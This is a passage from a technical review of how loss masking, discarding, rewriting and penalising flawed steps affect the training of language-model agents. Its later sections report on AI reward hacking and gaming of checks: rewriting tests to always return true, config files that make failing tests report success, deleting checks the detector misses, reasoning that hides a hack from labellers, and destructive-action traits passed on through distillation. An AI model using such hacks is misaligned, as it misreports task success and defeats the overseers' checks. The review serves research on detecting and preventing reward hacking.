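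| Part of the trajectory | Run that corrects the mistake | Run that builds on it | Loss mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (flawed) | Assumes that a missing year means the current year | The same | 0 |
| Step 2 | Rereads the issue and drops the assumption | Writes code that fills in the current year | 1 |
| Step 3 | Adds the error message | Changes the documentation to match the code | 1 |

In the run that builds on the mistake, every unmasked step is competent work towards the wrong goal. Training on these steps makes the model more likely to keep working towards that goal once it has made the mistaken assumption. The assumption itself is masked, so the model isn't trained either to make it or to avoid it.

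Suppose that before training, the agent makes the mistake in 10% of runs and carries on without correcting it in half of those, so 5% of runs end badly. If training on corrected runs lowers the chance of carrying on to 20%, then 2% of runs end badly. If training on uncorrected runs raises it to 90%, then 9% end badly. The mistake rate stays at 10% in all three cases, so a developer who checked only that rate would conclude that the mask had worked.

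Su and colleagues argue from gradients that the next action has the most influence on how the model represents masked text. This implies a similar contrast inside the model. When a mistake is later corrected, it is useful for the model to extract that something is wrong, but when it is not, it is useful to extract whatever helps the agent build on the mistake.

Uncorrected mistakes are common in the data developers use. Every failed run has at least one problem that the agent never fixed. Masking still helped slightly when JetBrains Research trained on failed runs and when the SWE-Lego data included partial successes, so any tendency to build on mistakes didn't outweigh the benefits of masking. Neither study compared corrected with uncorrected mistakes.

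The closest controlled evidence comes from pretraining. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated a token's two roles, as a target to predict and as context for predicting later tokens. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a large body of web text and trained GPT-2-large models on 9 billion tokens of it. The wrong tokens served only as targets for some models, only as context for others, and as both for others. The researchers measured the damage as the increase in loss on clean text.

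There were two kinds of wrong token. Random replacements came from anywhere in the vocabulary and were very surprising, with an average loss of 17.4 under a model trained on clean text. Plausible replacements were words that a language model ranked highly in that position. Their average loss was 6.6, not far above the 4.0 of the original words.

Random and plausible wrong tokens did similar damage when they were both targets and context. Plausible tokens did less damage than random ones when they were only targets, but more when they were only context. A random word is obviously out of place, so the model can perhaps learn to ignore it, whereas a plausible wrong word misleads the model about what comes next. The same reversal appeared in two other model families, SmolLM2 and Qwen3, and at every size tested.

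Yuan and colleagues then masked the loss at exactly the corrupted positions. For plausible replacements, this did not reduce the damage, but flagging the same tokens as unreliable in the input undid about 40% of it.

An agent's mistakes are usually plausible, since the agent chose them because they seemed to fit. If the result carries over to such mistakes, a loss mask leaves the more harmful part, their presence in the context, in place. But it may not carry over, for two reasons. The damage in this experiment was a worse fit to ordinary text, rather than copying of the error. Also, the original text continued unchanged after each wrong word, whereas an agent's later steps take its mistakes into account.

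Yuan and colleagues also tested how the text after a wrong word changes that word's effect as context. A more plausible wrong word did more damage when the following text didn't fit it, and less when the text did. A run that builds smoothly on its mistake therefore looks harmless by this measure, and the training loss would not show that the model was learning to build on mistakes.

Model-written runs may drift towards this pattern by default. As Yuan and colleagues observe, a model selects each token to fit the preceding text, then generates a continuation that fits that token. The choice goes untested unless something from outside intervenes, which in an agent's trajectory could be an error message or a failing test. This is one reason mistakes with clear feedback are better training material than silent ones.

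The success of the flag may also help explain why masking made so little difference when Ye and colleagues pretrained models on corrected mistakes. Yuan and colleagues describe those mistakes as marked in the input, because each wrong quantity came with a "go back" marker, so later steps never had to rely on a wrong quantity without a warning. A developer could likewise insert a critic's verdict into a trajectory, but the agent would have to learn to produce such verdicts itself, since it normally won't have a critic when deployed.

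### Reading its own mistakes in use

A deployed agent has to continue with its own errors in the context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that these errors make further errors more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning.

The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total.

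All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would take about 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake ($0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$).

Accuracy per turn might fall because the text gets longer or because it fills up with errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong.

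Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a correct history of 100 turns almost perfectly, but they still showed self-conditioning, getting worse when the history contained errors.

Qwen3 models that think before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models focus more on solving the task and less on continuing a pattern, or that the models may benefit because the software drops their earlier reasoning from the context. If the second explanation is right, agents that keep their old reasoning in context could still be affected. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results. Showing them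 only the most recent turns helped considerably, but most real tasks require an agent to remember what it did before.

More realistic tasks show signs of the same problem. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are loose because they include agents that repeated a useless action, which an agent may do simply because it can't find a better one.

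A later paper, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), studied Qwen3 models of the same sizes. It reports that when blocks of text were inserted into a long task, the models' handling of each step suffered far less than their ability to keep a counter. Inserting text is a different disturbance from planting errors, so this result is evidence about which part of a long task is fragile but doesn't settle how strong self-conditioning is.

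### Can masked recovery data reduce self-conditioning?

There is good theoretical reason to expect that masked content can still shape behaviour through the context. Sinha and colleagues attribute the effect of earlier mistakes on a model's later output to the model producing the most likely continuation of its context, since in recorded runs mistakes tend to follow other mistakes.

Suppose half the runs in a dataset come from a careful agent that makes mistakes on 1% of its steps, and half from a careless one that makes mistakes on 20%. At the first step, the chance of a mistake is 10.5%. After one mistake, the run is 95% likely to be the careless agent's, so the chance of another is about 19%. A model that fits this data well will make mistakes more often when its context already contains one.

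A perfect mask would remove this pattern, because the model would be trained to predict only good steps after a mistake. But if the critic catches only 28% of mistakes, as in the JetBrains Research study, the share of mistakes among the remaining targets is 7.8% at the first step and 14.5% after one mistake. Both figures are lower than they would be without masking, but a mistake in the context still nearly doubles the chance of another.

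The calculation assumes the model was trained only on this dataset. A real model starts fine-tuning with whatever tendency it picked up in pretraining, and a few thousand recovery examples may weaken that tendency without eliminating it.

Sinha and colleagues tested existing models and note that fine-tuning on a task might change their results. Evidence from related experiments is mixed. Qi and colleagues' refusal training shows that a model can learn not to continue a harmful opening in its context. But Wu, Kapur and colleagues found that their models corrected planted mistakes far more often than natural ones, so masked recovery data may help a model recover mainly from mistakes that arise in the same way as those in its training data.

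The running-total task would be a good direct test. A developer could fine-tune one copy of a model on masked mistakes followed by correct updates, and another on the same number of clean runs, then test both on histories with 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% planted errors. If masked recovery data works, the first copy's accuracy should stay flat as the errors increase, while the second's falls.

### The comparison that would separate the routes

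Masked flaws stay in the context and can affect the model through all of these routes, so comparing masked with unmasked training can't show which routes are involved. Training five versions of the same model would reveal much more. The first has no mask, the second has a loss mask, and the third has the flaws removed from its data. The fourth combines the loss mask with a stop-gradient, so that later losses can't change how the model represents the flaws. The fifth has a random mask that covers as many tokens as the loss mask.

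| Comparison | What a difference would show | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| No mask and loss mask | The effect of training on the flaw directly | Many studies, on coding agents, simulated tasks, mathematics and toxic text |
| Random mask and loss mask | Whether it matters which tokens the mask covers | Tyagi and colleagues, on private values and coding quirks |
| Removal and loss mask | The total effect of leaving the flaw readable during training | Rathi and Radford, on medicine; also the toxic-comment experiment |
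| Stop-gradient and loss mask | The effect of learning to represent the flaw | Apparently nobody |
| Stop-gradient and removal | The effect of learning what to do after the flaw | Apparently nobody |

The main missing experiment is the stop-gradient version. The closest precedent is the "myopic" training of Wu, Morris and Levine, but they blocked the indirect gradient everywhere and used no flawed text. Without the stop-gradient version, the difference between masking and removal in the medical experiment could come from either better representations of medical words or practice at predicting what follows them.

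Even after a flawed step is removed, a model can still infer it from an unmasked apology that describes it. To measure the effect of this inference, a developer would need another version that also removes later references to the flaw.

Each model should get three tests. The first measures the probability it gives to the flawed tokens in their original context. This needs no sampling, so it can detect small changes, and it shows whether training on the other tokens has made the flaw more likely. The second measures how often the model makes the mistake in fresh runs, which is what a user would notice. The third checks whether the model corrects a planted mistake, builds on it or makes another.

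The tests can give different results, and the differences help show what a model has learned. A model that has learned to build on mistakes would look normal in the first two tests and fail the third. A model that has inferred a bad habit from its own apologies would err more often in fresh runs but might recover well. To examine uncorrected mistakes, an experiment would have to include the same masked mistakes in both halves of the training runs, with one half correcting them and the other building on them.

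Researchers have used each of these tests, but rarely together and never on all five versions, as far as published work shows. Tyagi and colleagues counted quirks in freely written code, and Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the histories of models they hadn't trained.

The choice of task matters as much as the design. On SWE-bench Verified, masking has an effect of one or two points, which is too small to divide among several routes with any confidence. The AgentRefine data would be a better place to start, because the gap there is about ten points, large enough to show how much remains under removal, a stop-gradient or a random mask.

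## Does masking reward-hacked steps stop a model from learning to hack?

Masking alone probably won't stop a model from learning to hack. No published experiment appears to have masked only the hacked tokens and then measured how often the model hacks, so this answer relies on related results. They suggest that in SFT, a mask would stop the model from directly imitating the hack but might still train it on the reasoning that led to the hack. In reinforcement learning, the hacked run would still receive its reward, and training would still reinforce every unmasked step.

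### Which tokens are the hack?

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces a small environment in which hacks are easy to see. A model gets a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It returns the expression and the test that checks it in separate files, so it can also pass by rewriting the test.

In one example, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target is 57. The right-hand column below gives one reasonable set of masking decisions.

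| Part of the response | Role | Mask it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tries some combinations, such as 96 − 83 = 13 | Honest work | No |
| Claims that a search of simple combinations found nothing | Prepares the hack | Unclear |
| Plans to make the test accept any expression | Prepares the hack | Probably |
| Argues that this meets the requirement to pass the tests | Presents the hack as success | Probably |
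| Submits an empty expression | Abandons the task | Yes |
| Submits a test that always returns true | The hack itself | Yes |

The claim in the second row is misleading, because the problem has a simple solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10 = 57. The claim would be an ordinary mistake in another response, but this one uses it as an excuse for the hack.

A failed tool call is much easier to label than a hack, because it takes up one turn and usually produces an error message. A hack produces a passing test, and the agent may prepare for it with steps that honest agents also take, such as reading the tests to learn what the code should do.

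Some hacks are a single token, while others have no clear location. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics problems with a checker that wrongly accepted any negative number. One model worked through a problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of its answer. In another version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, and the model wrote plausible working that arrived at that number. Masking only the final answer in that case would still train the model on the false derivation.

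Finding a known trick in code doesn't prove that the code passed its tests because of the trick. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies three tricks, including a configuration file that makes failing tests report success. It counts a submission as a hack only if the submission contains one of the tricks, passes the ordinary tests and fails a stricter check that blocks all three. Otherwise the trick might never have run, or the solution might have been correct anyway. This rule labels whole submissions, so a developer who wanted to mask individual tokens would still have to decide where the hack begins.

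### What hacked demonstrations teach in fine-tuning

If a developer masks only the two submitted files in the example, the model still trains on the plan to override the test. It becomes more likely to write such a plan and, having written one, will probably carry it out. Masking the plan as well would help, but a wider mask leaves less of the response to learn from, and a fully masked response contributes no gradient, just as if the developer had removed it from the data.

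Khalifa and colleagues tested both ends of this range. They collected about 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini model and, as is common practice, kept those that passed the tests. Of the 15,599 they kept, about 1.2% (roughly 190) were hacks. They fine-tuned several models on this data and then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests.

Only two of eight models learned to hack when they went straight to reinforcement learning. Some of the others also learned to hack when they were first fine-tuned on the contaminated data. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended up hacking in 96.3% of its responses with greedy decoding and 85.0% at temperature 1, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hacked response before fine-tuning, the Qwen model's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

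Masking whole hacked responses should therefore work about as well as removal did. Masking only the rewritten test would probably give a result between near zero and 96%, but nobody has measured it.

The fine-tuned models, masked or not, almost never hacked until reinforcement learning began. A developer who tested a masked model right after SFT could therefore conclude that the mask had worked, even though an unmasked model would have looked just as safe.

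Incomplete masks might only delay the problem. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of 2,000 responses in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. If a labeller found three quarters of the hacks in the 20% set, about 5% of the responses would still be unmasked hacks. With 5% hacks, Llama 3.2 3B reached a hacking rate of about 80%, the same as with 10% or 20%, but later in training. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model levelled off at about 19% with 5% hacks, compared with 45–52% with 10% or 20%.

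*SimHack* (2026) covers 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding tasks and finds that when a model starts hacking depends on the training recipe and chance as well as its initial tendency to hack. Comparing one masked run with one unmasked run would therefore be weak evidence of whether masking works.

A model can also still read a masked hack, and reading hacks can lead it to hack. Hu and colleagues gave models several passing submissions from an agent that had learned to hack, all written for other tasks, as reference code. Without being trained on them, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 51.5% of its own submissions after seeing three references and 84.9% after ten, whereas GPT-5.5 almost never did. In a long run that covers several tasks, an early hack could encourage later ones, which would also need to be masked.

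### Can text without any hacks teach hacking?

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tested what happens when every final answer in the training data is honest. In its coding problems, one of the visible tests was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing that test. GPT-4o-mini did so in 28% of its responses when a system prompt urged it to pass the tests regardless. Azarbal and colleagues kept only honest solutions, which they checked with a language model and by hand, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the resulting 146 examples without the system prompt.

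The model then hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. A copy fine-tuned with the prompt left in hacked less often.

The most likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the honest code. Half of the responses mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one response, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning pointed out the error and discussed adding a special case for the faulty tests, but the model then wrote a correct function.

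Masking hacked code would have had no effect here, because the data contained none. Masking suspicious reasoning might have helped, but it's hard to say which reasoning is suspicious. Developers want a model to notice a broken test and still write correct code, and the response above does both. Readers of the post suggested training on the answers alone or masking the reasoning tokens. Azarbal agreed that the answer-only version would be valuable, but the post reports neither experiment.

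The effect also depends on the model. When Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned other OpenAI models on the same data, GPT-4o hacked more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before fine-tuning, hacked less. Every model still hacked more than its counterpart trained with the prompt left in. The dataset was small and covered one kind of task, and they don't think this mechanism explains hacking in frontier models.

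A stranger possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A teacher model receives a prompt saying that it loves cats, then writes sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on those numbers names the cat as its favourite animal more often.

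If hacking can spread this way, masking the hacks in a teacher's runs won't stop it, because the student can also learn the tendency from the teacher's honest steps. Subliminal transfer can't fully explain Azarbal's result, since it mostly requires the teacher and student to share a base model, and the effect also appeared in other base models.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found something similar in agents. They trained a teacher to prefer deleting things, had it carry out safe tasks, and discarded every run that named a destructive tool or contained a related word. Students trained on the remaining runs chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The students' rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training seeds. Discarding whole runs is stricter than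 masking, so a loss mask on the deletions would probably not have stopped the transfer either.

But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. With LoRA at rank 32, one student named the wolf in 50.4% of its responses, up from 8.9% before fine-tuning. Removing the system prompt used in training cut this to 12.9%, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their result may not hold for full fine-tuning.

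Nief and colleagues also cite earlier work that stopped subliminal learning by masking the loss on tokens where the teacher and student would have made different predictions. A mask can therefore remove a hidden trait if it covers the right tokens, but in this case those tokens were digits that no critic would have flagged.

### Reinforcement learning still credits the rest of the run

In SFT, the demonstration supplies the target, so a mask removes the only direct reason to imitate a hacked token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself and the reward determines how training treats it. With a loss mask, the update for one run follows

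$$\sum_t m_t\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $A$ is the run's advantage. Verma applies the routine mask on tool outputs in this way, but a hack is text that the model did write.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard bug. Two edit the tests and pass, earning a reward of 1, and six try honestly and fail, earning 0. The group average is 0.25, so the hacked runs have an advantage of 0.75 and the honest ones −0.25. (GRPO then divides both by the group's standard deviation, 0.433.)

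| Tokens | No mask | Mask on the edit | Hacked runs scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked runs: looking up the tests | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Hacked runs: editing the tests | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Hacked runs: reporting success | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Honest runs: every step | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The mask removes the credit for the edit, but the steps around the edit still get credit. If the agent looks up the tests in 20% of runs and edits them in half of those runs, it hacks in 10% of all runs. If training raises the lookup rate to 60% and the agent still edits the tests in half of those runs, it hacks in 30%.

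The masked edit itself can also become more likely, because training makes the honest attempts less likely. Suppose that at one token the agent chooses to edit the tests with probability 0.25 and to fix the code with probability 0.75. By the softmax gradient used earlier, the two hacked runs raise the logit for "edit" by $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.75 = 1.125$, before multiplying by the learning rate. The six failed runs raise it by another $6 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.375$, since making "fix" less likely makes "edit" more likely. The mask removes the 1.125 but leaves the 0.375, a quarter of the total.

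In general, if the eight attempts reflect the model's probabilities, the share of this push that remains after masking equals the current hacking rate, even when some honest attempts succeed. Masking should therefore work best while hacks are rare and become less effective as they become more common.

Scoring the hacked runs 0 removes both problems. Every run in this group then has the same reward, so training favors none of them. If one honest attempt had succeeded, the hacked runs would have a negative advantage and training would discourage them. This correction requires only one label per run, whereas masking requires identifying which tokens are the hack.

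### Correcting the reward, and what happens when the detector misses

Khalifa and colleagues tried several ways to stop the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from hacking. In one, called inoculation prompting, they told the model about the loophole during training and removed that instruction at test time.

| Treatment | Hacking | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | Declined |
| Hacks removed before SFT | Near zero | About 78% |
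| Penalty on hacked runs | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild instruction not to edit the tests | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict instruction | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% in training, almost none at test time | Fell early, then partly recovered |

Larger penalties worked better than smaller ones, and their effect carried over to other coding tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the penalties cut the share of passing solutions that were hacks from 38% to as little as 15%.

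Even the largest penalty, 0.75, left a hacked run with a reward of 0.25, which is still better than failing honestly. In the group of eight above, this penalty would have no effect under standard GRPO, because it would shrink both the hacked runs' advantage and the standard deviation that GRPO divides it by to a quarter of their size. Leaving formatting rewards aside, such a penalty can work only in groups that also contain honest successes. Countdown problems are easy enough that many groups probably contained some.

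These penalties also relied on a detector that caught every hack, which is possible in Countdown-Code because a hack always changes a file. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same environment with a detector that caught only tests rewritten to pass trivially. Under a penalty, the model stopped rewriting tests that way, but in about 26% of responses it instead deleted the check that each number appears only once.

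Ward and colleagues also tried filtering, which drops flagged runs from the update, in six simpler environments. This is nearly the same as masking every token in a flagged run, so it is the closest existing test of a loss mask on hacks in reinforcement learning. The models still learned to hack, almost always in ways the detector missed. In one environment, for example, the model answers simple questions such as the colour of a banana and gets an undeserved bonus for words like "actually" or "indeed". The detector flags "actually" but not "indeed". The models had only 135 million parameters, and the detectors were designed to have blind spots, so the results show that this can happen but don't establish how often it does.

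Their own method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to the model. Flagged runs update only one set, which the developer deletes after training, and the other set learns from unflagged runs. The remaining model therefore gets no gradient from flagged runs, just as if those runs had been fully masked. In the Countdown-Code experiment, hacking fell to nearly zero after the deletion, and the share of problems the model solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

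A loss mask alone might not work as well, because it doesn't set aside neurons to learn the hack. The neurons that were later deleted had learned the detectable hack, so the model kept using it during training and was less likely to discover others.

GRAFT also worked in SFT on agents' coding runs. Half of the runs were hacked, and the detector labelled one hack in five. When Ward and colleagues prompted the trained Qwen3-32B model to hack, it never did, whereas a model trained with every hacked run removed hacked in about 30% of tasks. Without such a prompt, models trained with most methods hacked in less than about 5% of tasks. Models hacked more often after ordinary training or training with only the labelled hacks removed, which suggests that masking only the labelled hacks would not have been enough. Each method had one training run and 99 test tasks, so small differences mean little.

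### Finding hacks that the reasoning hides

Masking depends on a labeller to identify the hacked steps, and the model's reasoning can mislead that labeller. When Hu and colleagues checked confirmed hacks by their trained agents, the reasoning hid the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for two Qwen models and nearly all cases for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The hack was still visible in the code, so a labeller that read the code could find it.

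Leaked answers are harder to detect because the text may show no sign of the shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues developed a method called TRACE for such cases. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer, and records how early the answer earns the reward. A model that already has the leaked answer can earn the reward after very little reasoning.

A detection method's F1 score is high only when it finds most hacks and raises few false alarms. On math problems with leaked answers, TRACE had an F1 score of nearly 1.0, while a language model reading the reasoning scored about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1.

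*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the gradient that each response would produce in training, compresses it, and sorts the results into two clusters. A person inspects 16 responses from each cluster to decide which contains the hacks. On code, this method scored about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for the language model. Using the method to select fine-tuning data also reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task.

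Both methods score whole responses, so a developer can use them to choose which runs to drop or penalise, but not which tokens to mask. TRACE comes closer to identifying those tokens, because it finds the point at which the model can already give the rewarded answer. But the tokens after that point may be ordinary reasoning, and the leaked answer is in the prompt, which the loss already excludes.

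### A direct test

Countdown-Code would suit a direct test in SFT. A developer could fine-tune four copies of one model on the same contaminated responses, masking nothing in the first, only the rewritten test in the second, the rewritten test and its plan in the third, and the whole response in the fourth. Differences may not appear until reinforcement learning, so each copy would then go through that same stage several times. If masking only the rewritten test kept hacking near zero, the hacked code would be what teaches the model to hack. If only the wider masks did, the plan would matter too.

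The banana question is simpler still for reinforcement learning, since the hack is a single word, "actually", which a mask can cover exactly. The calculation above predicts that masking the word would slow its spread but not stop it, and the filtering results suggest that "indeed" would replace it.

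## When should flawed steps be masked, and when discarded, rewritten or penalised?

Masking works best on runs that are mostly sound, when a labeller can find the mistakes and the later steps are worth learning. Discarding the whole run is safer if successful runs are plentiful, or if nobody can tell where the flaw begins, as with many reward hacks. Masking won't remove a bad habit the model already has. To remove one, the developer has to supply a better action at the same point or penalise the bad one. Penalising requires more accurate labels than masking does.

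### What happens to one failed run?

If a failed run has 40 steps and 10 of them are mistakes, a labeller that catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of the good steps will flag 8 mistakes and 3 good steps.

| Treatment | Good steps imitated | Mistakes imitated | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 30 | 10 | None |
| Discard the run | 0 | 0 | The task may drop out of the data |
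| Cut at the first flagged step | About 2 | Almost none | No recoveries remain |
| Delete flagged steps, join the rest | 27 | 2 | Later steps may refer to missing ones |
| Rewrite flagged steps | 27 | 2 | 11 new steps, which may also be wrong |
| Mask flagged steps | 27 | 2 | Flagged steps stay readable |
| Tag the whole run as bad | 30 | 10 | The model learns to write such runs when it sees the tag |
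| Penalise flagged steps | 27 | 2 | Training discourages 8 mistakes and 3 good steps |
| Penalise the whole run | 0 | 0 | Training discourages 10 mistakes and 30 good steps |

The figure for cutting is based on flagged steps scattered at random. Even if all ten mistakes came at the end, the three false alarms would still cut the run after about seven steps on average.

As a rough calculation, suppose that imitating a mistake does $c$ times as much harm as imitating a good step does good. Training on everything is then worth $30 - 10c$, masking $27 - 2c$ and discarding 0. Masking is the best of the three when $c$ is between 0.375 and 13.5. Training on everything is better below that range, and discarding is better above it.

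Real labellers can be much worse. JetBrains Research checked its critic against 444 steps that people had labelled. The critic found 28% of the harmful steps, and only 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. In the 40-step run, it would leave about 28 good steps and 7 mistakes in the loss, so discarding would be better once $c$ passed 4. Adding failed runs lowered the student's score without a mask and raised it with one, which by this measure would put $c$ between about 3 and 4. These numbers are rough, because the calculation treats all steps as equally useful and all mistakes as equally bad, but they show that a weak labeller leaves little margin for masking to beat discarding.

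### Discarding a run or cutting it short

Discarding failed runs requires only a verdict on each run, such as a test result, but the discarded runs come mostly from hard tasks. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, found that GPT-4 solved only about 35% of the training tasks in WebShop, the shopping simulation. Even after they repeatedly trained a smaller model on its own successes as well as GPT-4's, about half of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed still had no successful run.

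Retrying failed questions yields fewer new successful runs each round. In *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 attempt questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several sources. They had a total of 1,620 successful runs after one attempt per question, 1,950 after retrying the failures and 2,120 after a third round.

Developers can also combine discarding with masking, since successful runs contain mistakes too. *SWE-Lego* masks errors in mostly successful runs. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a narrower version, keeping 6,548 successful runs and masking only the turns that caused a formatting error. Training on these runs raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from about 11% to 20% on SWE-bench Verified, though that gain comes from the whole recipe. A badly formatted command never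 runs, so masking it is unlikely to remove part of the eventual fix, whereas the JetBrains critic may have removed such parts from successful runs.

Cutting a run at its first mistake requires finding only that mistake, but it must be identified correctly. One analysis in *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) started with 88 wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems and kept 58 in which the first substantive error could be reliably located and repaired without changing the approach. Nine of those 58 had no text before the faulty stage, so cutting there would have left nothing to train on.

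The text before an error can also be the starting point for a better attempt. *MedEvo* (2026), a method for medical reasoning, keeps the model's correct opening word for word and adds a hint about the error after it. The same model then gets up to five tries to write an acceptable continuation.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning on problems that a model almost always solves. The model receives the first 10–90% of a wrong solution in its prompt and must finish the problem. The researchers choose the prefix length that brings its success rate close to a target. This makes an easy problem hard enough to learn from, and the model practises recovering from its own errors.

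### Deleting or rewriting the mistake

Deleting a mistake and joining the remaining steps often leaves a record that makes no sense. The date-parser agent, for example, would apologise for a guess that no longer appears in the record. Also, if the agent edited a file in the deleted step, later observations would still show the edit, and the model would learn to expect changes that no remaining step made.

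Gaps may matter less in reasoning that involves no environment. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) trained two Qwen models on 1,000 reasoning traces and got a higher average score by dropping the middle of each trace than by keeping the full trace. It dropped the middle whether or not it contained errors, so the result shows only that a model can tolerate a gap. Apparently nobody has compared deleting mistakes with masking them in agents' runs.

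Rewriting replaces the mistake with a better action. Masking a wrong guess teaches the model to search after guessing wrong, while replacing the guess with a search teaches it to search instead of guessing. But the rest of the original run no longer follows from the new action, so the developer must either end the example after that action or rerun the agent from there.

*GeoDisaster* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse disaster data, trains on single corrected decisions. It replaces each faulty action with one that can be checked against the task's rules and reference files. It does this even though successful runs are available, because a successful run can contain an error that later steps made up for. *Motif 3* uses a preliminary model to find risky decisions in failed runs, create related cases, and obtain a corrected action or continuation for each.

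Rewriting a flawed step takes more knowledge than labelling it, because the rewriter has to know the right answer. In *Are failed agent traces actually usable as fine-tuning data?*, a discussion on the Hugging Face forum, one participant suggests rewriting only when the record shows the fix or an outside check confirms it. The fix is obvious if an agent used a calculator for a weather question when it had a weather tool, but if the agent gave a weak answer, a rewriter may produce one that only looks better. The advice is sensible, but the thread contains no data to support it.

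### Telling the model which runs failed

A developer can also label failures instead of masking them. Negative-aware training, which Wang, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a sentence to each task, asking for a correct solution if the run succeeded and an incorrect one if it failed. The model trains on both kinds of run with the ordinary loss. At test time, the prompt always asks for a correct solution.

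They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 successful runs, with or without 10,000 failed ones, and tested it on school mathematics problems.

| Training data | Correct answers | Faulty tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 35.6% | 3.6% |
| Successful and failed runs, no tags | 44.4% | 10.5% |
| Successful and failed runs, tagged | 46.9% | 7.9% |

Most of the gain came from the failed runs, which taught the model to reason better but also to make more bad tool calls. The tags undid only a little over a third of the increase in bad calls. Masking the bad calls in the failed runs would have removed the direct training on them and kept the training on the reasoning, but the study did not test this.

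Poor data can also hurt a model even when it is tagged. When the failed runs came from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B instead of GPT-3.5, adding them lowered the average score on four sets of mathematics problems from 55.9% to 52.7%.

A model trained on tagged runs learns to produce bad ones on request. That does little harm in arithmetic, but tagging is a poor choice for insults or reward hacks, because a user might find a prompt that works like the bad tag.

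### Penalising failed runs

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) penalised whole failed runs with a method called exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO). They fine-tuned an agent on expert runs and let it attempt the same tasks. They then paired each failed run with the expert's successful one and trained the agent on the pairs with DPO, the preference loss described earlier. On household, science and shopping tasks, this raised Llama-2-7B's average reward over five tests from 62.1 to 69.4 out of 100. Training on the agent's own successes instead raised it only to 63.8.

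Chen and colleagues object that a failed run may contain correct steps, and training against the whole run discourages those too. DPO cancels any opening that the preferred and rejected runs share, but two agents rarely write exactly the same reasoning. Penalising single steps is more precise, but it depends on the labeller. If the JetBrains critic chose which steps to penalise, about 40% of them would not be harmful. Masking those steps instead would only lose them as training examples.

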